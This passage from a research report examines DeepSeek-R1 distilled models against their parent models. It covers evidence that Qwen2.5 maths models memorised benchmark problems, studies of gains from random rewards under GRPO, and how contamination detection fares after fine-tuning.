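| MATH | 51.9 | 68.0 | 77.0 | +16.1 | +9.0 |
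| GPQA Diamond | 31.8 | 48.0 | 50.5 | +16.2 | +2.5 |
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 80.5 | 88.4 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| IFEval | 80.4 | 87.5 | 92.1 | +7.1 | +4.6 |

The newer version accounts for about a third of the total gain on MATH and half on HumanEval, but only about an eighth on GPQA Diamond. If these proportions applied to the distilled models, size would explain most of the 70B model's lead in science and less of its leads in mathematics and programming. They may not apply, because DeepSeek's training could have given the 8B model much of what the newer version added. The table also cannot show the effect of starting from an instruct model instead of a base model, since all three of its models are instruct models.

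### The A-Eval study

In *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company China Unicom compared all six distilled models with instruct models on practical tasks. They used 678 hand-written questions with reference answers, covering text understanding, information extraction, text generation, logical reasoning and task planning. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the reference answer.

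Zhao and colleagues call their baselines the "original instruction-tuned models" and discuss performance before and after reasoning enhancement. Only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is an earlier stage of the distilled model it is compared with. The other five baselines are Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the original developers made from the same base models as the distilled versions.

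The study reports that overall scores rose by 1.63 per cent for the Qwen family and 2.65 per cent for the Llama family, and logical reasoning scores by 9.50 and 19.92 per cent. The Qwen figures must exclude the two maths models, whose overall scores rose by 212.47 and 68.19 per cent, so they cover only the 14B and 32B models. The Llama figures combine the 8B model, which was compared with another model built on the same base, and the 70B model, which was compared with the model it was fine-tuned from.

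Most of the Llama gain in logical reasoning seems to come from the 8B model. Zhao and colleagues place the 70B parent in the 75 to 80 score band for logical reasoning and its distilled version in the 80 to 85 band, a gain of at most 10 points, or about 13 per cent. If the Llama family's 19.92 per cent gain is a simple average of the two models' gains, the 8B model must have gained at least 26 per cent over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So the family figure mainly shows that DeepSeek's training produced a better logical reasoner at 8B than Meta's did.

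As with the MATH gains, the larger figure for Llama doesn't show that distillation works better on that family. The models in the two averages differ in size, and the Llama 8B baseline, which scored below 60, left more room to improve than the other three. Language may also matter, because most of the questions are in Chinese. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen2.5-32B outperforms the larger Llama model both before and after distillation. Chinese is not among the languages that Meta supports, but it is common in DeepSeek's training data, so some of Llama's gain in "logical reasoning" could come from better Chinese.

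The study also found that the distilled 8B and 14B models did worse than their instruct counterparts at text understanding, information extraction and text generation, and that the distilled 32B model did worse at text understanding. The distilled models were trained from base models and never had their counterparts' instruction tuning, so these results don't show that distillation damaged these abilities. They may have improved on their base models in all of these tasks, but by less than the instruct models did. Testing the three base models on the same questions would show whether distillation improved them.

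The study reports only one case in which a distilled model did worse than its own parent, in task planning at 70B, and its text and table disagree about it. The text lists Llama-3.3-70B as getting worse at task planning after distillation, but the table of score bands shows an improvement, with the parent between 75 and 80 and the distilled model between 80 and 85. If the loss is real, it would be the most informative one in the study, because it would mean that DeepSeek's training had weakened an ability the model already had.

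A small change in either direction could also be noise. If the questions are spread evenly, each category has about 136. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, a category average then has a standard error of about 2 points. The loss should be measured again before anyone relies on it.

Zhao and colleagues also found that reasoning models gained most on hard questions and sometimes did worse on easy ones. For the five models with sibling baselines, this may only mean that ordinary instruction-tuned models already answer easy questions well. None of this undermines the study's main purpose of helping users choose between finished models, for which an instruct model is the right baseline whether or not it is the parent.

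### Papers that misstate the parents

Published descriptions of the parent models contain enough errors to be worth checking. Zhao and colleagues name the parents of all six distilled models correctly, but they describe Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a tuned version of "Llama-3.3-70B-Base", a model that Meta never released and that therefore can't be added to the study. The 14B model's parent could similarly be mistaken for "Qwen2.5-Math-14B", because the two smaller Qwen models have Qwen2.5-Math parents, but no Qwen2.5-Math model of that size exists.

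Calling an instruct model a "base model" is a subtler error, and DeepSeek encourages it by listing all six parents under that heading. For the 70B model, the mislabeled checkpoint is still the correct parent, so subtracting its score from the distilled model's remains a valid comparison. At 8B, the same habit leads to the wrong checkpoint, as in NVIDIA's model card, which names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting point. A paper can prevent both errors by giving the full name of each baseline checkpoint and stating whether it is the distilled model's parent or a sibling.

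## Evidence that Qwen models had seen benchmark problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the parent of the 7B distilled model, can complete many published competition problems word for word from their opening lines. It almost never does this for problems published after its release, and Llama-3.1-8B rarely does it for either group. This is strong evidence of contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in the model's training data. How much contamination raised the Qwen models' scores is less certain, because a model can memorize a problem's wording without memorizing its answer.

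In mid-2025, researchers found that Qwen's maths models improved on standard benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards. One proposed explanation was that the training brought out answers the models had already memorised.

### The partial-prompt test

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first 80, 60 or 40 per cent of each benchmark problem and letting them continue the text. In the main version of this partial-prompt test, the model picks the most probable token at every step, and the prompt has no chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply. If a base model saw a problem often enough in pretraining, the rest of that problem should be its most likely continuation.

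In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" from a MATH-500 problem. It completed the original question, which is about how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed the same opening as a multiple-choice question about divisors instead.

Wu and colleagues score the continuations in three ways. Exact match is the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduces without any difference. ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest common subsequence, the same measure of overlap that Qwen used in its filter. In its usual form, if that subsequence has L words, the true ending has m and the model's text has n, the score is

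F = 2PR / (P + R), where P = L/n and R = L/m.

Answer accuracy is the share of cut-off problems for which the continuation contains the correct final answer.

The test covers MATH-500, AIME 2024, 272 quantitative problems from MinervaMath, and 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are easier contests that lead to the AIME. For comparison, it includes AIME 2025 and the 100-problem May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after Qwen released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. The table gives exact-match percentages when the model sees the first 80, 60 and 40 per cent of each problem.

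| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2 | 40.2 / 21.2 / 8.2 | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6 |
| AMC | 55.4 / 42.2 / 36.1 | 49.4 / 33.7 / 28.9 | 4.8 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 / 20.0 / 16.7 | 30.0 / 13.3 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 0 / 0 |
| MinervaMath | 2.9 / 0.4 / 0 | 2.9 / 0.4 / 0 | 2.2 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 |
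| LiveMathBench | 5.0 / 0 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 |

The results from giving the models 80 per cent of each problem are the least informative, because a short ending is sometimes easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at that length, although it could not have seen them. At 60 per cent it completed none of them, but it still completed more than half of MATH-500. Llama completed only 3.8 per cent of MATH-500, so these endings are not simply predictable. Qwen completed no problems in either of the two newer sets, so it cannot guess the wording of a problem just by being good at mathematics.

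The ROUGE-L scores show the same pattern. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 78.1 on MATH-500 and 32.8 on LiveMathBench, while Llama scores 40.6 and 31.9. A score of about 30 therefore seems typical of a plausible but different ending.

The 20 per cent result for AIME 2024 represents only six of 30 problems. Still, if the 2024 and 2025 problems were equally easy to reproduce, there would be only about a 1 in 84 chance that all six came from the 2024 set. The models reproduced almost none of MinervaMath, although it is older than Qwen2.5. A benchmark can therefore be public for years without models being able to reproduce it, so each one needs to be tested separately.

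The general Qwen2.5-7B also reproduces problems, but when given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduces the rest less than half as often as the maths-specialised model. The specialised model's extra mathematical pretraining probably strengthened its memory of the benchmark. A researcher who mistakes Qwen2.5-7B for the 7B distilled model's parent therefore picks a baseline with less memory of the benchmark and less mathematical training than the real parent.

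These results are hard to reconcile with Qwen's statement that it filtered MATH problems out of its pretraining text. The filter's overlap threshold may partly explain the discrepancy. If Qwen measured overlap relative to the whole training sample, a long web page containing a single MATH problem would have passed. Qwen does not describe the calculation in enough detail to check this.

### Remembering a question and knowing its answer

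Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reaches the right answer from an incomplete problem. On MATH-500, its accuracy is 72.2 per cent with the full text, 63.8 per cent with the first 80 per cent of the text, 53.6 per cent with the first 60 per cent and 41.2 per cent with the first 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues treat this as a further sign of contamination, and they contrast it with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy of 2.4 per cent with the first 60 per cent.

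Llama-3.1-8B is a poor control for this measure because without a chat template it answers only 1.6 per cent of the complete problems. Its low score on partial problems mostly reflects its failure to produce answers at all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison, answering 43.6 per cent of the full problems and 15.0 per cent when it sees only the first 60 per cent of the text. A model can therefore sometimes get the answer without the whole question. For example, the missing part may only specify the answer's format.

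A model that remembers the text of a problem can also fill in the missing part and then solve the problem in the ordinary way. By a rough calculation, this could explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on shortened problems. Given the first 60 per cent of the text, the model reproduces the exact ending of 54.6 per cent of the problems. If it then solved those at its usual rate of 72.2 per cent, it would answer 39.4 per cent of the whole set correctly. If cutting the text lowers its success rate on the other problems to about a third of the usual rate, as it does for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, those problems would add about 11 points. The total would be 51 per cent, close to the observed 53.6.

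Memorised answers are therefore not needed to explain the result on partial problems. The calculation assumes that the remembered problems are no easier than the rest, and it cannot show whether memorised answers contribute to the 72.2 per cent itself.

The AIME 2024 results show more directly that a model can remember a problem's text without remembering its answer. Given the first 80 per cent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduces the endings of 17 problems but answers only four correctly, so it gets the answer wrong on at least 13 of the problems it completes.

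However, the model also answers four AIME 2024 problems correctly at every length, from the full text down to 40 per cent. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are unlikely. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the four problems are the same each time. If they are, the model needs only 40 per cent of the text to answer every problem it gets right on this contest, which is difficult to explain by mathematical ability alone.

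The partial-prompt test shows that the Qwen models reproduce benchmark text. It is an inference that their scores are inflated, and comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 does not establish by how much. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B always picks the most probable token, it scores 13.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 16.7 per cent on AIME 2025. Averaged over 16 sampled answers, its scores are 18.3 and 6.9 per cent. The drop in the sampled scores suggests inflation, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also drops, from 5.4 to 0.4 per cent, so the 2025 problems may just be harder for models of this size.

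### Random rewards on Qwen, Llama and OLMo

Results from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted this work. Their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, studied reinforcement learning of the kind behind R1, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. Shao and colleagues replaced this reward with progressively worse ones and kept the rest of the training the same.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500. After training, its score had risen by the following amounts:

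| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each response had a 50 per cent chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The general Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 41.6 per cent, also improved with every reward except the random one.

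Unlike the Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8 per cent, gained only when the reward carried some information about the right answer. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0 per cent and made significant gains only with correct rewards. Random and wrong-answer rewards left both models' scores about the same or lowered them.

The gains on AIME fit the idea that contamination played a part. On AIME 2024, random rewards and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have seen, the flawed rewards changed its score by between -0.4 and +4.5 points. The two tests are fairly comparable because they have the same format and come from the same contest, but the gains represent few problems, about three for 10.2 points and between one and two for 4.5.

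### Training on new arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues repeated the MATH-500 experiment and again found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from random and wrong-answer rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. They considered whether Qwen had memorised the test problems or was strong enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. They argued that if the second explanation were true, flawed rewards should also help on problems Qwen had never seen.

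They therefore wrote a program to generate a new dataset of arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. The program takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins these at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The dataset has 20 sets of 1,000 problems, with between one and 20 steps. Because the expressions are randomly generated, a long one is very unlikely to have appeared in Qwen's training data.

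The answers often run to many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be given. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, Wu and colleagues used

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 6,490.42, an answer of 6,490.92 earns about 0.75. An answer of 6,500 earns about 0.5, because the absolute error uses up its whole half of the reward while the relative error is tiny.

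They trained on the five-step and ten-step sets, splitting each into 700 problems for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better on average than its best of 16 attempts before this training. With random or wrong-answer rewards, training was unstable and any improvement was marginal. When they inverted the reward, so that good answers scored badly, performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it did not surpass its own best of 16 attempts before training.

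These results support only the conclusion that random rewards do not help Qwen at every kind of mathematics. Wu and colleagues go further, concluding that the results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation and point directly to contamination. But besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in that it requires long, precise calculation without interpreting a question or choosing a method, and its reward is continuous instead of all-or-nothing. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with ten-step arithmetic, whether or not the model had seen the competition problems before. New competition problems in the style of MATH would be a closer test.

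### What random rewards can amplify

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any consistent effect must come from the model and the training algorithm. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm they used. Clipping limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability.

For each token, GRPO computes the ratio r between its current probability and its probability when the model wrote the response. It also gives each response an advantage A, which is positive if the response scored above the average for the same problem and negative if it scored below. Leaving aside a separate penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, training then maximises

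min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With random rewards, A averages zero, so inside the range the upward and downward pushes cancel. Above the range, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below it, clipping does the opposite. The average effect is to push a token back towards its old probability.

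This effect is lopsided for tokens that were already likely. In an example from Wu and colleagues with ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.85 triggers the upward push if it falls below 0.68, but it would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, to trigger the downward push. A token at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Over many updates, random rewards therefore tend to make the model even more likely to write what it already tended to write.

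Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. Random rewards then no longer reliably produced the gain of roughly 21 points, although some runs without clipping still reached high scores by chance. Both groups accept that clipping matters, but Wu and colleagues argue that it strengthens memorised answers, while Shao and colleagues argue that it strengthens useful habits from pretraining.

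Shao and colleagues studied most closely the models' habit of writing Python code as part of a solution. The models cannot run the code, so they also write its predicted output. The table shows how often each model did this on MATH-500, and how its score changed when the researchers forced every response to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python.

| Model | Responses with code, % | Normal score, % | Score when forced to use Python, % |
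|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |

Both maths-specialised models are more accurate when they use code, while the others are less accurate. Training with random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses containing code from 65 to 95.6 per cent as its accuracy rose. Before training, the model got 60.9 per cent right when it used code. Shao and colleagues give its accuracy without code as both 28.0 and 35.0 per cent, but only the lower figure is consistent with its overall score of 49.4 per cent. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* says that much of the training's effect on these models was simply to make them use code more.

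In another experiment, Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any response containing Python. As they had predicted, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting its answer in a box then stopped helping. Rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500, so something other than code must contribute.

The model's habit of using code also gives a reason to doubt that it merely recites answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, which should make a memorised answer wrong. But it stopped using code when they retold the same questions with a different story. They suspect that its pretraining data included many worked solutions with code. If so, the habit and the contamination may have a common source, and the model may have learned a method that it associates with the wording of particular benchmarks.

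A simpler explanation is that the model's starting score was too low. The 49.4 per cent comes from Qwen's default prompt, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up blog post, reports that irrelevant text in the prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training. Wu and colleagues measured 72.2 per cent with no template. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8 per cent, so most of that gain may come from learning to cope with the prompt. Wu and colleagues say something similar about the apparent gains from reinforcement learning, although they also see the higher score without a template as a sign of memorization.

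*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions the contamination account. It studies random rewards on training problems that it treats as absent from Qwen2.5-Math's data, and argues that clipping mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Its evidence is that none of its datasets appear among Qwen's listed training sources. This is weak evidence, because Qwen's training data could have included web pages containing the same problems. Even if the training problems were new to Qwen, the model could still have seen the test problems.

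In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the main explanation for the gains from random rewards, and treat reasoning in code as one example of a behaviour that clipping can amplify. They state that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They agree with Wu and colleagues on this, but do not attribute the gains to memorised answers.

### A search for the memory inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B

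In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the cause of these gains inside the model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on flawed rewards. Of the six benchmarks they ran, they concentrated on MATH-500 and MinervaMath, which they regarded as contaminated, and LiveMathBench, which they used as a clean control. They called a question "leaked" if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards.

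Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable. When Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the pattern in Qwen as a growing shortcut from a question to its stored answer.

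To locate the shortcut, they copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answers came back. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately, worked better than copying the output of the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of an answer and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the model's internal representation to it. They found no comparable recovery in Llama or OLMo.

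Restoring the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model lowered accuracy on the leaked questions from 98 to 86 per cent on MATH-500 and from 88 to 72 per cent on MinervaMath. Accuracy barely changed on questions that the model had answered correctly all along, and it stayed at 70 per cent on LiveMathBench's "leaked" questions. In a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the parent of the smallest distilled model, restoring the same layers lowered accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5 to 2.6 per cent.

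These experiments show that part of the gain depends on particular layers, but it is less clear that those layers retrieve memorised answers. The definition of "leaked" does not require memorisation, so it also covers questions that the model now gets right because it uses code or handles the prompt better. The original model scores 78 per cent on the leaked MATH-500 questions in this part of the study, although by definition it had got them wrong. The two measurements presumably used different settings, in which case the original model could already solve many of these questions.

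Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of MinervaMath's 272 problems from the first 60 per cent of the text, yet restoring the original layers reduced accuracy more on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. If the layers mainly retrieved memorised benchmark answers, one would expect a larger drop on MATH-500. The Llama and OLMo controls do not resolve this. Flawed rewards hardly improved those models, so the absence of the pattern in them does not show that memory causes it in models that did improve.

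Yan and colleagues' most selective test suggests that the shortcut accounts for a minority of the gains. They trained a simple classifier on layer 19 to recognise leaked questions, and dampened 50 selected neurons in that layer only when the classifier gave a high score. This happened for 79 of the 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The other 109 answers stayed correct, either because they did not depend on the shortcut or because dampening these neurons was not enough to block it. The classifier never gave a high score on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores there did not change.

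### The 14B and 32B parents

The Qwen2.5 models that Wu and colleagues tested all have 7 billion parameters, so the results do not directly cover the base models of the 14B and 32B distilled models. There is reason to expect some contamination in those base models too, because Qwen included its specialised mathematics data when pretraining the general Qwen2.5 models, and the general 7B model already reproduces benchmark problems.

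Results for the newer Qwen3 family suggest that larger models may reproduce more benchmark problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen3 base models complete 21.8 per cent of the problems at 4B, 32.0 per cent at 8B and 43.6 per cent at 14B. On AIME 2024 the figures are 16.7, 23.3 and 33.3 per cent, and on AIME 2025 all three models complete none. If Qwen2.5 follows the same trend, its 14B and 32B base models will complete more of MATH-500 than the 21.2 per cent that Qwen2.5-7B completes. This is a guess, because Qwen3 is a different generation with different training data. Running the partial-prompt test on the two larger Qwen2.5 models would measure their rates directly.

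*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 instruct models on problems with altered rules of arithmetic, such as a plus sign that means multiplication. The models had to infer the new rule from examples. With 512 examples, they scored 49.3 and 57.6 per cent respectively, so they can solve some problems that they could not have memorised. The study does not show whether they also remember the standard benchmarks, and it did not test the base models that DeepSeek started from.

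Memorisation is harder to test in the distilled models themselves, because further training can hide it. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the tuned chat version of Qwen3-14B completes only 7.4 per cent of the problems, against 43.6 per cent for its base model. A chat template alone has a similar effect, lowering Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer accuracy on the same partial problems from 53.6 to 20.2 per cent. A distilled model that failed to complete benchmark problems could therefore still have memorised them, and its parent's result without a template would be the better guide to what it had seen before distillation.

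## How contamination and prompt format change the measured gain

Contamination can make the measured gain from distillation too small if the parent already uses what it memorised, or too large if only the distilled model does. The 1.5B and 7B models show no sign of a large error in either direction. Each gains about as many points over its parent on AIME 2025, which neither it nor its parent could have seen, as on AIME 2024. However, these contests are too small to rule out a large error. The prompt and the token limit affect the gain far more. The 7B model's gain on MATH-500 ranges from 22 to 94 points depending on how researchers prompt the parent, and a short token limit turns the gain into a loss.

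### How contamination can hide or exaggerate a gain

Imagine two equally hard tests, one that the parent saw in pretraining and one that is new to it. The scores below are invented.

| Invented scores | Parent | Distilled model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen test, in both cases | 50 | 93 | +43 |
| Unseen test, case 1: the parent already uses what it memorised | 30 | 85 | +55 |
| Unseen test, case 2: distillation teaches the model to retrieve it | 50 | 80 | +30 |

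In case 1, memorization adds 20 points to the parent's score on the seen test. It adds only 8 points to the distilled model's score, because that model can solve most of the problems anyway, so the seen test understates the real gain by 12 points. In case 2, the parent has memorized the problems but does not use what it memorized. Distillation causes the model to use it, which adds 13 points to the distilled model's score alone and overstates the gain by that amount.

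More generally, let G be the gain on unseen problems, and let c_D and c_P be the points that contamination adds to the distilled model and the parent. Then

Y(D) − Y(P) = G + c_D − c_P.

The seen test gives the same two scores in both cases, so a researcher who runs only that test cannot tell which case applies. The answer may even depend on the prompt. A chat template sharply lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on shortened problems, so the same parent might use what it memorized under one prompt but not under another.

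### Three routes into a distilled model

Benchmark problems can reach a distilled model through its parent, the 800k set, or text the teacher wrote. The evidence is strongest for the parent, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce many benchmark problems from their opening lines. The distilled model starts from the parent's weights, so this route affects both scores and can make the measured gain too large or too small. The other two routes affect only the distilled model and would normally exaggerate its gain.

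DeepSeek reports filtering its training data for ten-word overlaps with benchmarks. Nobody outside the company can check the 800k set, but outsiders can estimate how much a failure of the filter would matter. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by about 11 points with clean data, and by about 20 when the data also included half of the benchmark questions with long solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 19 and 26 points. Contaminated training data could nearly double an apparent gain, although these simulations are not evidence that DeepSeek's data contained benchmark problems.

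The teacher's outputs are a separate route for contamination, even when the questions are clean. If the teacher memorised a benchmark problem during its own training, it could reproduce parts of the problem or its solution when answering a similar one. There is no direct test of this. The nearest evidence comes from *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which runs models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place. R1 scored 70.0 per cent on AIME 2025, which postdates its release, so it can solve most problems of this kind without having seen them. Its solutions to older problems are therefore less likely to be mainly recitation, though some could be.

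### Detecting contamination after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also tested whether ten existing detection methods could find the contamination they had introduced. Each method gives every question a score that should be higher if the model trained on it. The researchers report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model trained on scores higher than a randomly chosen one it didn't. The AUROC is 50 per cent for random guessing and 100 per cent for perfect detection.

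Immediately after the Qwen model was fine-tuned on contaminated data, the best detection method averaged 89 per cent. It requires data resembling the training set, which is a problem for anyone testing DeepSeek's models. Several simpler methods, which use the probability the model assigns to its own responses, averaged about 73 per cent. The contamination was still detectable after four more epochs of fine-tuning on clean data.

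Reinforcement learning hid much more of the contamination. After a short run on clean problems, the best detection method fell to 80 per cent and one of the simpler ones from 75 to 61, but most of the inflation in the model's scores remained. The researchers attribute the drop in detection to clipping, a part of the algorithm that also helps explain Qwen's gains from random rewards. Reinforcement learning could not have hidden contamination in the distilled models, which were not trained with it after their fine-tuning, but it could have done so in the many models other developers have since made from them.

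Detection almost failed when models were contaminated after they had learned to reason at length. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the distilled models on half of the benchmark questions with long solutions. Average scores rose by 11.8 points for the Llama 8B model, 2.7 for the Qwen 7B and 9.4 for the Qwen 14B, yet no detection method averaged above 66 per cent on any of them. A version of the partial-prompt test scored between 50 and 57. The training raised the models' confidence about equally on seen and unseen questions, which removed the difference that the detectors rely on.

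Any contamination in the 800k set would be closer to the first experiment, in which the models were trained on the benchmark questions while still learning to reason at length. Detection worked fairly well there, but only because the researchers knew which half of each benchmark was unseen. No one outside DeepSeek has a list of unseen questions for the distilled models. Questions from a newer contest could replace the unseen half, but the test might then detect a difference in difficulty or style instead of contamination. A negative result from the usual detectors would be weak evidence that a distilled model was uncontaminated.

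### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

A more direct approach is to measure the gain on problems too new for either model to have seen. DeepSeek released the distilled models in January 2025. The two halves of AIME 2025 took place on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested the two smallest distilled models and their base models on both contests, averaging scores over ten runs with different random seeds.

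| Score, per cent | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 5.7 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | −6.4 |
| Gain at 1.5B | +17.4 | +16.6 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.3 | 39.0 | −13.3 |
| Gain at 7B | +31.6 | +30.3 | |

All four models did worse on AIME 2025, but each parent fell by nearly as much as its distilled model, so the gains hardly changed. If the contests were equally hard, c_D − c_P would be about 1 point in both pairs. Most of what DeepSeek's training added on AIME 2024 therefore seems to carry over to problems that were not in the models' training data.

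Balunovic and colleagues report 2025 scores for the larger distilled models but not for their parent models, because they leave out models that do not reason at length. The distilled models score 49.2 per cent at 14B, 60.0 at 32B and 55.0 at 70B, which is 20.5, 12.6 and 15.0 points below the scores DeepSeek reported for AIME 2024. Without the parents' scores, it is impossible to say how the gains changed.

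As with the parents, these falls may only reflect a harder contest. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the distilled Llama 8B model's score fell from 43.3 to 33.3 per cent, even though its parent showed little sign of having memorised the AIME 2024 problems. The distilled Qwen 7B model's score fell by 14.4 points in the same tests. Qwen's memorisation of the 2024 problems might explain the extra 4.4 points, but they amount to little more than one problem.

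Balunovic and colleagues use human results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. If contestants at a given rank score the same in both years, a model that matches them in 2025 should also match them in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, and an early Qwen reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less widely known contest. This is good evidence of contamination among reasoning models in general, but it depends on the assumption that whatever makes a problem harder for students makes it harder for a language model to the same degree.

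Small samples limit all of these comparisons. At 7B, random variation between runs alone gives the difference between the two gains a standard error of about 3 points. If the gain also varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error would be 6.4 points for the average over 30 problems and 9 points for the difference between two contests. Chance could then plausibly produce a difference of 12 or 13 points, the size of the error in the invented example.

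The near-equality of the gains also depends on measuring them in points. The 7B parent's score fell by more than half from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, while the distilled model's fell by a quarter. Distillation multiplied the 7B model's odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones) by 4.2 on AIME 2024 and by 6.7 on AIME 2025, and the 1.5B model's by 3.2 and 4.7. On this scale, AIME 2024 understates the gain, as in case 1. Neither scale supports a firm conclusion, because the 7B parent's 2025 score represents fewer than three problems.

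AIME 2025 is not perfectly clean either. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of its 30 problems, though they judge that these are mostly easy and do not affect the overall results. To measure only the gain on new problems, a researcher could leave out AIME 2024 and run all six pairs on the four answer-based 2025 contests that Balunovic's group collected. These have 130 problems in total, which would halve the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

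### How the prompt changes the parent's score

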